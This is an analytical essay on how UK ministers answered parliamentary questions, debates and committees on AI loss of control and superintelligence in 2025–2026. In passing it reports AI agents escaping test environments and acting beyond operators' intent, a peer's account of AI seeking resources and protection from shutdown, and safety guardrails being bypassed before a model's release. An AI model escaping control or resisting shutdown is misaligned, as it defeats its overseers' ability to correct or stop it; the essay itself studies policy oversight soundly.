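Lord Goldsmith's question was the only one of the eight asked after the incidents of July 2026, when AI agents broke out of their test environments. By then DSIT no longer existed, and the question went to the Foreign Office because it concerned other governments. Lord Wood replied that AISI shares information on frontier models with its counterparts abroad, and that Britain chairs the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the EU and France. Lord Wood didn't say whether ministers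 had discussed regulation with anyone.

Lord Wood also left out the summer's incidents, although the government had already told parliament about them in a written statement, which ministers can make without waiting for a question. In that statement, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told MPs on 7 September that AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators never intended, in incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself. The operators had left the agents to work for hours or days with little or no supervision. He also said AISI had found that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The reply to Lord Goldsmith's question three weeks later included one sentence about "serious risks".

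### The sentences that come back

All four sentences in Baroness Lloyd's answer of 17 December to the Conservative peer Lord Robathan, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, had appeared two weeks earlier in Narayan's answer to an MP. Both answers contain the phrase "the UK need to be prepared", where Baroness Eaton's version had "needs".

The sentence about "considerable debate and uncertainty" appears in three of the eight answers. Baroness Lloyd also used it on 12 November 2025, when a peer asked what powers over superintelligence the government was considering for future legislation (Parallel Parliament has the text). Narayan used a version of it on 21 January 2026, when asked about safety mechanisms for artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches human ability across most tasks.

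In five of the eight answers, ministers also say that AISI's role is to "build an evidence base", though the stated purpose of the evidence varies slightly. They told Baroness Eaton that it would help the government understand the "security implications" of the risks, and told Lord Robathan that it was for understanding the risks themselves. By April 2026, the purpose was "to inform government decision making".

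The clearest case of reuse is from 5 March 2026, when Narayan gave the same answer, word for word, to two questions that had been tabled on the same day. One asked how DSIT defined loss of control, and the other asked what mechanisms coordinated preparation for it across government. The answer left out an "as" in the phrase "as well the propensity of models", and the same error appeared in his reply on 27 March to a question about incidents in critical national infrastructure.

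Some wording in written answers stays the same when the minister changes. In July 2025 Clark wrote that the government was "hugely optimistic" about how AI would improve British lives, then warned that advanced AI could lead to serious security risks. Her successor, Narayan, wrote nearly the same in January 2026 but left out "hugely".

Officials do sometimes edit the text. In December 2025 Narayan wrote that loss of control "warrants close attention", and in March 2026 he left those words out. The Alignment Project had "up to £15m" to distribute in December and "up to £27m" in March. Other figures did not change. On 28 October 2025 Narayan told an MP that AISI had tested "over 30 models", and on 28 April 2026 the total "to date" was still "over 30". Somebody probably pasted in an old figure that was still technically true, though AISI may have tested hardly any new models in those six months.

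Departments have practical reasons to reuse text. Reusing a sentence that policy officials and a minister have already approved avoids fresh checks, and members may read any change of wording as a change of policy. DSIT also received several questions on this subject at once, and Narayan answered at least four on 5 March alone. Departments even share text explaining how they write answers. In Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025), the Leader of the House of Lords describes the process in almost the same words that DSIT had used six weeks earlier.

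According to an answer headed *Written Questions*, the Commons Table Office has had an AI feature since May 2026 that finds earlier questions at least 80% similar to a new one, so that staff can review them. The feature is only for duplicate questions, while most of the duplication in this sample is in the answers.

### Counting five kinds of statement

The eight answers contain 40 sentences, and each can go under one of five headings.

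| Kind of statement | Example from the eight answers | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging the risk | The possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" | 12 |
| Describing existing work or policy | AISI "has tested over 30 models" | 26 |
| Stating a conditional intention | "further steps, where required" | 2 |
| Making a checkable commitment | None | 0 |
| Declining to answer | None | 0 |

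Nearly two-thirds of the sentences in the eight answers describe what the government already does or thinks. No sentence makes a checkable commitment, meaning one that names an action precisely enough for someone else to verify it, ideally with a date.

The sample is small and hand-picked, so its percentages would not hold for all written answers on AI. A few of the classifications are also debatable. In April Narayan wrote that the government had "committed to work with regulators to boost their capabilities". This counts here as a description because it reports an old commitment and sets no measure of success. Lord Wood's remark that governments "must work with industry and researchers" to develop safeguards counts as acknowledging the risk, because no other category fits better. Another reader might classify both differently, but neither could count as a checkable commitment.

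The Alignment Project's "up to £27m" is a ceiling, though such a precise figure can be mistaken for a promise to spend that amount. A member can verify that the fund exists, but the government could spend £5m without breaking its word.

Ministers do openly refuse some questions outside the sample. In January 2026 an MP noted that AISI had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 before release and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same access to their latest models. Narayan began his reply, as recorded by Parallel Parliament, by saying that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". The table counts only open refusals like this one as "declining". If it also counted answers that left out what the member asked for, most of the eight would fall into that category, at least in part.

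The best candidate for a checkable commitment is a borderline case from 27 November 2026, also outside the sample. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked which aspects of AI security the government would prioritise when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. She named three possibilities, including the use of AI in cyber-attacks. In the answer published by UK Parliament, Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, wrote that AI would be at the heart of the presidency and that the government would "share full details of our policy priorities for the G20 following the Miami Summit".

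This passes part of the test. Elmore said the government would publish its priorities, and anyone can check whether it does. The timing is less definite, since "following" a summit sets no deadline, though it would be odd to publish them after the presidency had ended. He promised nothing about their content. The priorities could omit all three of Collins's subjects and he would still have kept his word, so members will have to wait for publication to learn whether they include any commitments on AI security.

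### What a full answer on loss of control would contain

The question about defining loss of control should have been easy to answer. The MP asked how DSIT defined the term and whether other departments used the same definition, and neither part required a forecast or a new policy.

A one-sentence definition would be enough to answer the first part. A good answer would also specify where the threshold lies and whether the definition covers both passive and active loss of control, the two routes that the House of Lords Library had described to peers in January. For example, an agent that escapes its test environment for an afternoon before staff shut it down might count as a loss of control or only as a warning of one.

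The second part of the question called for a yes or no and the names of the departments. "No, each department uses its own" would have been a complete answer. The government had commissioned the research organisation RAND to study how to prepare for loss of control. In July 2025, the House of Lords Library reported, RAND recommended that governments work with developers to establish a clear, shared definition of loss of control and set criteria for detecting it. Seven months later, the MP was in effect asking whether ministers had followed that advice.

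Narayan began his five-sentence reply by saying that models might pose new risks by behaving in unintended or unforeseen ways, and that many experts took seriously the possibility of this leading to loss of control. He gave a cause of loss of control but didn't define the term. He then mentioned AISI's research into capabilities that could help AI "evade human control", which suggests that he had the active route in mind, and went on to the Alignment Project. He finished with a sentence about legislation, which the MP hadn't asked about, and didn't mention other departments.

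Yet other departments were using the term. In November 2025 the Home Office minister Lord Hanson told a peer who had asked about MI5's warning that AI's "misuse or loss of control poses serious risks", according to the version on Parallel Parliament. Jarvis, at the Cabinet Office, had used the term eight days before Narayan's answer, when he described DSIT's own register. It's hard to see how officials could have written loss-of-control scenarios for that register without some working idea of what the words meant. They may have had a definition they preferred not to publish, or several that conflicted, but Narayan's answer doesn't indicate either.

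If the Home Office counts only irreversible escapes and the Cabinet Office counts any escape, they could disagree about whether an emergency is under way. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still put defining the harms and acceptable risks first in its list of gaps.

### Are ministers right to answer this way?

Ministers can reasonably defend repeating an answer for the sake of consistency. A written answer states the position of the whole government, and members would rightly complain if Baroness Lloyd told peers one thing in December while Narayan told MPs another. Lord Robathan's question was close to the one Narayan had just answered, and there was no reason for the assessment to change in a fortnight. Stable wording also lets a patient reader compare two answers and see that a fund has grown by £12 million. But these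 reasons only justify giving the same answer to the same question, and on 5 March 2026 Narayan gave two different questions the same answer, which fitted neither.

Secrecy is a better reason in some cases. AISI works with the national security community, and it sees unreleased models because companies choose to show them. If ministers announced which models were under test, a company might be less willing to share the next one. That could justify Narayan's refusal in January. Secrecy doesn't explain why DSIT could not define a term or say whether it had carried out a risk assessment. Jarvis confirmed that the risk register existed and included loss of control without revealing anything in the scenarios. When a subject is secret, openly refusing to answer is fairer to the member than writing about something else.

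The House of Lords Library told peers that policy is hard to design because the likelihood, nature and timing of loss-of-control incidents are uncertain. A minister who named a date or a threshold in 2025 might have been proved wrong by the following summer. This is a good reason not to make rash promises about the future, but it has little bearing on questions about what the government has done or is doing, such as Baroness Eaton's.

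The critics' case is strongest on conditional promises. In October 2026 Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed the government's latest pledges on AI, which accompanied a speech by Narayan. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* quotes her objection that ministers would "consider" stronger protections and "explore" changes to a cyber security bill, with "no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Her objection to these announcements applies equally to the two conditional sentences in the sample, in which Narayan promised further steps "where required" and legislation "where any serious gaps exist". He didn't say what evidence would reveal a serious gap or who would decide, so nobody can show that the condition has been met. His statement in another answer of 5 March that the government "will remain vigilant" has no condition, and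 is just as hard to test.

An accurate answer can also mislead by leaving something out. In January 2026 an MP asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model that AISI judged a serious risk for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Narayan replied that sector-specific laws gave powers to act. His examples, as recorded in Parallel Parliament, were the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, and legislation that protects against chemical and biological incidents. Neither would stop a company from releasing a model to the public. He would surely have named such a power if it existed, but he left the MP to infer that it didn't, when he could have said so. Ten months later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed a "power to stop" among the ten gaps it identified.

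## What do debates and oral questions add to written answers?

On 29 January 2026, ten members of the House of Lords spent 47 minutes discussing whether Britain should seek an international moratorium on superintelligence. Baroness Lloyd then replied for the government without using the word "moratorium" or "superintelligence".

She did explain why the government preferred a different course, which ministers did not do in any of the eight written answers. When ministers speak, they read out much of the same text that officials use for written answers, but they also have to argue a case, and other members sometimes interrupt them. Their remarks then are often more revealing and sometimes less accurate.

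### Lord Hunt's argument

Lord Hunt asked what plans the government had to propose a moratorium. His speech, which Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces with the rest of the debate, rests on five premises:

1. Superintelligent AI could be catastrophic. Besides AISI's warning about irreversible loss of control, Hunt cited Dario Amodei's fear that individuals could use powerful AI to develop biological weapons that kill millions.
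2. The companies won't slow down by themselves, because each feels compelled to move faster than its competitors.
3. No country would gain from losing control of AI. Armed forces increasingly build it into their systems, and even the United States and China have an interest in keeping command of those systems.
4. Rival states have agreed to limit dangerous technologies in times as turbulent as these. His examples were a nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention of the 1990s.
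5. Britain is well placed to lead and could profit from doing so. The Warnock committee's early rules on embryo research later gave British fertility science a competitive advantage.

His conclusion was less definite than his question. He called at one point for a moratorium and at another for safeguards so that development "proceeds only in a safe and controllable manner". A moratorium would stop companies, while safeguards would let them continue under conditions. He may have wanted a pause until the safeguards existed, but he didn't say so. Lord Stevenson teased him for giving the debate a confusing title.

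The weakest step in the argument is from the third premise to the conclusion. A government can fear losing control of AI and still prefer to take that risk rather than let a rival get ahead. Hunt admitted that the major military powers had a strong motive to use AI for decisive advantage. Demis Hassabis described the same problem among companies when he said he would favour a pause if everyone else joined in.

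The treaties are mixed evidence too. Hunt said that over 98% of the world's nations had ratified "those agreements". That is true of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the nuclear treaty he meant was presumably the 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles, which the United States made with the Soviet Union alone and abandoned in 2019. Lord Clement-Jones also cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals, and told peers that every country had signed it within two years. It took effect within two years, but the last countries did not ratify it until 2009. That is slow for a technology that he had just said many experts expect within five to ten years.

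### Support and dissent

The speakers were evenly divided. Hunt, Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Foster, the Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger and the Bishop of Hereford wanted an international prohibition or something close to it. The other five doubted that a moratorium would work or did not want one.

Clement-Jones made the argument that most directly threatened the government's position. He said that ministers regulate the use of AI, but nobody can regulate the use of a system more intelligent than the regulator, because people will already have lost control of it. Any effective rule must therefore apply during development. This is why pointing to the medicines regulator does not answer Hunt. The argument doesn't establish that the rule should be a moratorium, and Clement-Jones also mentioned ControlAI's proposals for licensing and for safety demonstrations before deployment.

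Strasburger described two ways people might lose control of AI. An AI that improved its own algorithms and designed better successors could advance too fast for people to intervene. Another might learn that resources, influence and protection from shutdown helped it reach its goals, and set about acquiring them. He said reviews of expert opinion put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 5% to 20%, when even 1% would be unthinkable in aviation. Aviation engineers can estimate failure rates from millions of flights, though, while the figures for AI are only experts' guesses. His point about how much risk to accept still holds, because nobody has good grounds for putting the probability near zero. He conceded that a moratorium would be hard to agree and even harder to enforce, but saw no alternative.

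The bishop argued that good decisions depend on wisdom and love as well as intelligence. He said a moratorium is the only safe course until people can build those virtues into machines and shut the machines down safely.

Lord Markham, a Conservative, made the best case against a moratorium. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium and huge facilities that other countries can observe, and North Korea still built them. He thought superintelligence would need far fewer resources and be easier to hide, and that whoever built it first would probably win everything. He argued that a moratorium would therefore hold back the countries that obeyed it. He preferred to spend heavily on checking that models are aligned and on developing a "kill switch", which Britain could offer to the world.

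Markham kept referring to a "one-sided" moratorium, although Hunt had proposed an international one. Markham's argument still applies if some states would cheat, but his claim that superintelligence would be easy to hide is doubtful at present. Three weeks earlier, Lord Goldsmith had told peers that the most advanced systems depend on scarce chips, the few machines that can make those chips, and massive data centres. Inspectors could watch all of these. Nobody on 29 January explained how such inspections would work, or what would happen if developers learned to train powerful models with far less hardware.

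Lord Tarassenko, who thought a moratorium unenforceable, also showed that one would be hard to draft. He used a Google DeepMind scale that runs from level 1, equal to an unskilled person, to level 5, better than every human. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, has already reached level 5 in its narrow field, while general AI is still at level 1. A carelessly worded ban on "superhuman" AI would therefore cover a useful scientific tool. Lord Patel, another crossbencher, mentioned the same protein research as a benefit worth protecting, and recommended measured regulation in cooperation with countries such as South Korea and Australia.

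### Baroness Lloyd's reply

Baroness Lloyd took Hunt's subject, though not his premises, as her guide. Set against those premises, her reply looks like this:

| Hunt's premise | What Baroness Lloyd said | What she left unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence could be catastrophic | AI must stay "secure and controllable", and AISI tracks capabilities that could help it evade control | Whether the government recognises a risk of extinction, as Baroness Foster had asked it to |
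| Companies are racing and won't stop | AISI works closely with the companies and has tested more than 30 models | What the government would do if a company ignored AISI's findings |
| Every country has an interest in keeping control | Britain works with partners at the UN and coordinates a ten-country network on testing AI | Whether ministers have discussed any limit on development with the United States or China |
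| Rival states have agreed limits before | Britain helped to shape the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Whether she thought a treaty limiting development desirable or possible |
| Britain should lead | Britain should lead in developing and deploying AI, and in setting standards that others can follow | Whether leadership could include proposing a moratorium |

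The £15 million for alignment research and the 30 models also appear in written answers, but Baroness Lloyd went further than those answers. She said of AISI's voluntary work with developers that "we think this is the best way to proceed", a judgement that members can dispute. She ended by arguing that Britain's ambition to lead in AI "will keep us safest of all", because the country's resilience depends on being competitive and on having influence over who builds the models.

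The trade press took this as the government's real answer. Hersey (2026) reported in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* that the minister had used the strategy to dismiss Hunt's call. The argument is serious where the danger comes from a hostile state or from dependence on foreign suppliers, but much weaker for loss of control, since a system that its developers cannot control is no safer if it is built in Britain. The argument also accepts the race that Hunt was complaining about.

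Baroness Lloyd answered few of the other members' requests, though she did tell Lord Stevenson how Ofcom was recruiting expert staff. Tarassenko asked when the department would announce a consultation on general AI, and whether it would consider compelling companies to open their models to AISI. She made no checkable commitment in reply, saying that the government was "prepared to step up", that she would keep the House updated on any proposals, and that she could not speculate about legislation.

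The government's account of its international work barely changed over the next five months. When a peer raised the global governance of AI on 23 June, the minister's first answer listed AI summits, the G7, the UN and partnerships with other countries' institutes, according to Westminster Brief's transcript.

### The debates of December and early January

Hunt had an advantage over Iqbal Mohamed, who opened the Westminster Hall debate of 10 December 2025, because Hunt asked about a single policy. Mohamed's motion was about AI safety in general, and the members who spoke after him raised many different issues. Mohamed had prepared with help from PauseAI, a campaign group that had also sent MPs a briefing. He warned of extinction and called for a cross-party AI bill and a select committee on AI. Of the twelve backbenchers who then got three minutes each, only Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh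 nationalist party, spent his whole speech on superintelligence.

Lake wanted a global prohibition until scientists broadly agreed that development could be safe. He said it would work only if the United States and China joined, and he asked the government to bring them together at another safety summit. Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, replied in effect that this was naive, because hostile states would not observe international rules on developing AI. Peers would have a longer version of this argument seven weeks later. In his closing speech, recorded by Parallel Parliament, Narayan did not take a side. He told Lake that Britain was working closely with allies and leading discussions at the G7, the OECD and the UN, but said nothing about a summit or a prohibition.

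Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, asked Narayan for the timetable of an AI bill and whether it would make companies evaluate frontier models before release. He said that the government did not speculate on legislation. He spoke for eight minutes and did not mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of control. He was more open about nearer harms. When Sarah Russell, a Labour MP and equality lawyer, interrupted to say that she knew of no British case about the kind of biased algorithm she had described, he offered to look at any gaps she found in equality law. He also promised to look further at standards for AI sign language. He gave no date or test for either, and the debate produced no checkable commitment on catastrophic risk.

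Lord Fairfax's debate on 8 January was more focused. Lord Leong, replying for the government, accepted none of Fairfax's three demands: public recognition of the extinction risk, a British ban and an international one. He praised AISI, explained regulation at the point of use, and described growth zones, training schemes and investment in British companies.

Much of Leong's speech used the same material as Narayan's. Both ministers began by saying that science, technology and AI would shape the country's future prosperity, and then mentioned a new package of reforms and investment for "national renewal". Narayan told MPs in December that the technology secretary had spoken about chatbots "last week". Leong told peers in January that she had done so "just this month", which looks like a line from an old draft. His sentence about a "long-term, science-led approach" later appeared, slightly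 altered, in a written answer of 5 March reproduced by Parallel Parliament. Baroness Lloyd also used his passage on "evidence-based foresight" afterwards, in her reply to Hunt.

But Leong departed from the text when he had to think aloud. Baroness Cass, a crossbencher, had just told him that she feared the world had less than five years to act. He said that nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, 10 or 20 years, and after "five" he added "perhaps even less than that".

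Later Clement-Jones interrupted Leong to ask whether regulating use was "giving a free pass to general AI developers". According to Parallel Parliament (2026), Leong replied that AI has several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and that the government was still trying to find out at which level to regulate "before we come up with a solution". The standard wording presents regulation at the point of use as settled policy, but Leong suggested that the government hadn't finished deciding. Minutes later he said he personally thought one AI bill covering everything would be very difficult. Members had been asking about the promised bill for months, and this was a franker account of the obstacles than Narayan had given them.

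Leong also made promises that others could check. One was to train 7.5 million workers in AI skills by 2030, which had little to do with Fairfax's subject. He also said he would go through Hansard, write to members whose questions he had not answered, and place a copy in the Library, where the public can see it. When Baroness Kidron pressed him on copyright and on how much British companies were gaining from the government's AI fund, he said he would write to her too. Neither promise to write had a deadline or committed the government to a policy, but both went further than anything in the eight written answers.

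### What a follow-up question can extract

A member who asks an oral question can immediately follow up with a supplementary question, and other members can then ask their own. Officials prepare ministers for these follow-ups. On 26 January, when Hunt urged the government to start discussing safety controls with other countries, Baroness Lloyd replied with the standard sentence about regulation at the point of use. Narayan gave an MP nearly the same sentence in an answer dated 28 April, which is also in Parallel Parliament.

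Clement-Jones was more specific. He said that eighteen months after the election, the government had published neither the consultation it had promised on the most powerful models nor a draft law, and asked how it could claim to take superintelligence seriously. Baroness Lloyd said she would keep peers updated "should and when" there was a consultation "ahead of any potential legislation", which committed the government to neither.

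Baroness Lloyd gave her most useful answer when Lord St John of Bletso, a crossbencher, asked what superintelligence might do to the labour market. According to Parallel Parliament, she said that AISI had reported a sharp rise in AI capabilities over 18 months, with continued growth "almost certain", and was tracking capabilities that would test the limits of human control. A few minutes earlier she had told Hunt that people still debated whether superintelligence was achievable. The two statements are compatible, but the later one makes it harder for a minister to treat the subject as remote. Lord Browne then asked her to assure the House that existing regulatory structures were adequate. She described efforts to strengthen regulators but did not give the assurance. The session added a little to the standard wording but produced no commitment that could be checked.

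On 3 February Lord Leong told Baroness Berger that some experts expected AI that could exceed human capabilities by 2030. This was a stronger statement than his on 8 January, when he said that some experts expected artificial general intelligence by that year. He added that such AI would significantly affect the economy and national security. Later in the session Lord Ranger, a Conservative, said that most experts expected general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, if ever. Leong did not challenge this, so Hansard contains both dates and no estimate from the government.

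Several of Leong's other answers did not address the question. Viscount Colville, a crossbencher, described a Californian law that requires developers to publish an assessment of a frontier model's catastrophic risks before releasing it, and asked whether Britain might do the same. Leong agreed that more was needed, then talked about investment, AI skills and small businesses. Berger asked when regulation would come, and Leong cited a "SPACE framework", a name that was later queried.

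In reply to Tarassenko, Leong said that AISI tested frontier models against "clear red lines, including autonomous self-replication and deception", and that it had conducted more than 30 such tests "in the last couple of months" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). These red lines would be valuable if crossing one prevented a model's release, but AISI has no power to block releases. The figure of 30 is also suspicious, because Narayan's written answers give the same total for all AISI's testing. Leong probably presented a running total as two months' work. On 22 January he had already told peers that AISI did "all the necessary tests" before companies released any products (Parallel Parliament, 2026), although AISI has no power to require any test.

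Leong was a government whip, one of the party managers who also speak for departments in the Lords, which may explain why his wording was looser than Narayan's. On 3 February he went well beyond the standard text, but a member who relied on what he said would have believed Britain had stronger safeguards than it did. He made a checkable commitment, to equip some 10 million people with AI skills by 2030, but none on catastrophic risk.

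Narayan was more careful in the Commons on 20 May. Mohamed asked him whether voluntary commitments through AISI were insufficient given scientists' warnings of existential risks, and what concrete steps the government would take towards enforceable international standards. Narayan replied that existing regulations applied at the point of use and that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allowed the government to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content. The Act was a new element, but it had little to do with existential risk. He described AISI's arrangements as "voluntary requirements on top", a phrase that does not make clear what anyone is required to do.

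Dodds tried again five months after her questions in Westminster Hall. She said AISI's testing had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Even Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, wanted compulsory vetting before release. Narayan replied that many of the images were already illegal and that "of course we have ongoing conversations on further policy" (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026). This was a small concession, since he had refused in December to speculate about legislation at all, but he didn't name a policy or say who was discussing it.

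Sir Oliver Dowden, a Conservative former deputy prime minister, got a more specific reply by asking about a particular company. Narayan told him that AISI had engaged with Anthropic before it deployed its Mythos model. In January Narayan had refused in writing to give a running commentary on model testing, though his answer to Dowden in May may only have repeated what was already public. He said only that he would keep under review the cyber security bill that Dowden wanted to change. When the Liberal Democrat Victoria Collins asked where the AI bill was, he talked about the government's action plan. He made no commitment that day that anyone could check. Westminster Brief shows that in July a minister answered a Lords question on AI legislation by pointing to a "regulation for growth Bill".

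The questions of 16 June were harder to deflect because they followed a decision by a foreign government. A peer told the House that the White House had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to block non-US citizens from using two models, Mythos and Fable. The minister added that the models were now unavailable worldwide, including in the United States. The first questioner wanted AISI to draw up red lines for AI systems used in Britain. The minister said that AISI had early access to models and was working on alignment. She did not say that it already had red lines, although Leong had told the same House four months earlier that AISI was testing models against them.

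Another peer said that AISI had found ways around the models' safety guardrails before launch, including some that could let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer asked whether the minister would now give AISI a statutory power to delay or prevent a launch. According to Westminster Brief, she confirmed the testing and did not dispute the rest. She said that the government had advised companies and regulators on how to protect themselves, and that sector regulators were best placed to understand the risks. A hospital or bank regulator can tell its own sector to prepare, but it cannot stop an American company from releasing a model. The minister's answer stayed close to the standard wording, and the most informative thing about it was that she did not defend the voluntary system at its weakest point.

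In the same session, Tarassenko asked the government to fund a British AI model that the Alan Turing Institute would help to train, and the minister offered to come back to him on the proposal. A Labour peer asked whether she would copy her letter to the whole House, and she agreed, so every member would be able to read a reply that would otherwise have been private. Members could check whether she kept this commitment, although it had no date and concerned British technological independence rather than catastrophic risk. The request worked because it was narrow and did not commit the government to a policy. Colville's question in February was also narrow, but a yes would have committed the government to a new duty on developers.

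### Is it worth doing without a vote?

A minister can lose the argument in any of these settings without having to change policy. Even if all ten speakers on 29 January had backed Hunt, they could not have required Baroness Lloyd to open negotiations.

Short speaking times hamper debate on this subject more than on most. The advisory limit on 29 January was four minutes, apart from Hunt's opening. When Baroness Neville-Jones overran, a whip interrupted her to leave the minister ample time to reply. Tarassenko joked that it would take a superhuman effort to say anything intelligent in four minutes. Members had time to say that a moratorium was necessary or unenforceable, but hardly any to examine how one might be enforced, even though the case for a moratorium depends heavily on enforcement.

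The order of speeches also favours the government. Baroness Lloyd made her argument about competitiveness at the end, when nobody could reply. Mohamed did get a couple of minutes, but only after Narayan had finished. Members can get round this by interrupting, as Clement-Jones did in January, or by coming back another day. On 3 February, five days after Baroness Lloyd had praised the Council of Europe's convention on AI, Clement-Jones read her words to Leong from Hansard and asked when Britain would ratify it. Leong listed the international bodies Britain worked with and gave no date. But Clement-Jones had shown that the government was citing as an achievement a treaty it had not yet ratified.

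That kind of follow-up depends on having a named minister's words on the record, and it matters little whether the words were wise. Leong's claim about red lines is useful to members because it is specific enough for them to ask him what the lines are, who drew them and what happens when a model crosses one. The Church Times reported the moratorium debate at some length, quoting Hunt and Clement-Jones, so the record also reached people who do not read Hansard. A debate also gives members something to read beforehand. The House of Lords Library wrote its briefing on loss of control because Fairfax had secured a debate.

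Debates also draw in new members. Twelve peers spoke before the minister on 8 January and ten on 29 January, 20 different peers in all, since only Foster and Clement-Jones spoke in both. Some came to disagree and ControlAI helped bring others, but ideas also passed between members who wanted different things. On 8 January Baroness Harding, a Conservative, asked Leong to consider a modern version of the Warnock committee, because AISI studied what models can do but nobody was deciding what they should do. She put the idea to Baroness Lloyd on 26 January. Three days later Hunt used it in his case for a moratorium, and Tarassenko, who opposed the moratorium, proposed it as the alternative. On 3 February Tarassenko asked Leong for a commission or working group of experts on superintelligence. No minister accepted or rejected the idea in any of these four sessions.

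## What have select committees found, and how have governments replied?

A select committee member who gets a vague answer from a minister can ask again straight away, and the government is expected to reply in writing to the committee's report.

Four committees have examined AI in this way since 2023. Two reported in 2024, under the Conservatives, and thought existing regulators could cope if they got more help. The other two reported in autumn 2026, under Labour, and both wanted an AI bill and a new regulator. In the hearings before those later reports, ministers admitted more frankly than before that Britain could do very little if a company was about to release a dangerous model.

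### The science committee asks who refused

The Commons science committee published its interim report in August 2023, seven months after Michael Cohen told it that superhuman AI could kill everyone. The MPs set out twelve challenges for governing AI and put the threat to human existence last, after subjects such as bias, copyright and jobs. They asked ministers to analyse gaps in existing regulation and to include a narrow AI bill in that November's King's Speech, which lists the laws a government plans to pass. The government replied that month without promising a bill.

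On 8 November 2023, within a week of the AI Safety Summit, the committee also put about 100 follow-up questions to Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, and Emran Mian, a senior official at DSIT. The transcript, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2023), shows that five of the MPs present had also been at Cohen's hearing in January. No minister attended, so the witnesses could explain what companies had agreed at the summit but could not change the policy.

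The leading companies had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that by the following May the committee had found that AISI had been unable to get access to some developers' models for this testing, which was meant to be a focus of its work. The MPs called on the next government to identify any developers that had refused, which they regarded as a breach of the summit agreement. This is the inquiry's most important finding on catastrophic risk, because the British system depends on companies agreeing to testing.

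Rishi Sunak called a general election on 22 May 2024. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee agreed its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), the next day and published it on 28 May. The MPs addressed their conclusions to whoever won the election, as they explained in their press release, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. They thought it right to leave AI to each sector's regulators, but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if that proved inadequate.

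Labour won the election, so Labour ministers had to deal with the recommendations. In January 2026, Narayan went against the recommendation on naming companies by refusing to tell an MP which developers had given AISI access.

A month later, on 25 February 2026, Dame Chi Onwurah, who now chairs the science committee, joined the Joint Committee on Human Rights for its hearing with Narayan and asked whether the government had completed the gap analysis. He replied that the government looked for gaps one harm at a time, and gave the example of chatbots that fell outside the Online Safety Act. Onwurah pointed out that this was one gap and asked for examples from elsewhere. Narayan described talking to civil society groups and said that regulators routinely review their own rules. When she asked whether every regulator had reviewed the gaps for AI, he said he couldn't answer for those outside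 his department and offered to write to her.

Narayan, the minister for AI, also told her that he had not "seen a single look" at gaps across AI as a whole. MPs had asked for that analysis two and a half years earlier. His method of searching sector by sector has some merit, because an online safety regulator and a medicines regulator will each know their own field best. But a model that escapes its developer's control doesn't belong to any of their fields, so this method is the most likely to miss it.

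Finally, Onwurah asked whether the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, as the government had said in January 2025 that it intended to do. According to the uncorrected transcript from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, Narayan replied that AISI's access to models was unmatched and said, "I have seen no reason to suggest that its institutional design requires reform". He promised to keep the question under review. Neither he nor anyone else mentioned the government's earlier intention.

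### Why a Lords committee wanted less attention to catastrophe

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) examined large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It thought ministers had made a different mistake by becoming too preoccupied with catastrophic risk.

In an exchange published by UK Parliament, the committee's chair told Viscount Camrose, then the Conservative minister for AI, that the March 2023 white paper had presented AI mostly as an opportunity. She said the emphasis moved towards safety and risk once the government set up its AI taskforce. Peers on the inquiry were questioning Camrose about excessive caution. He now supports ControlAI, which thinks governments are far too relaxed about AI.

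The committee based its view partly on probability. It judged that existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within a decade. It also thought catastrophes short of extinction, with thousands of deaths in Britain, were unlikely within three years, although it could not rule them out.

Another reason was that nearer dangers were getting too little attention. IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* describes this as a recurring theme of the inquiry. The peers thought language models would mainly help criminals and hostile states do familiar things, such as hacking and spreading disinformation, more cheaply. A government focused on the risk of extinction might neglect these threats.

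The committee also worried about British industry, arguing that Britain could fall behind if the government concentrated narrowly on guardrails. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, who chaired the committee, told Tech Monitor that risks needed attention if the country was to benefit from AI, "but we need to be proportionate and practical". The committee's argument surprised industry observers, who thought the government was already taking a light touch.

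The last reason was about who shapes the rules. Ian Hogarth, the chair of AISI, was concerned that private companies were defining the frontier of the technology themselves, which could create a conflict of interest. The government relied on a small group of experts, many with links to those companies. Peers therefore recommended better safeguards in DSIT and the regulators against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink". Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it is supposed to oversee. For example, a large developer might welcome expensive safety rules that a small competitor could not afford.

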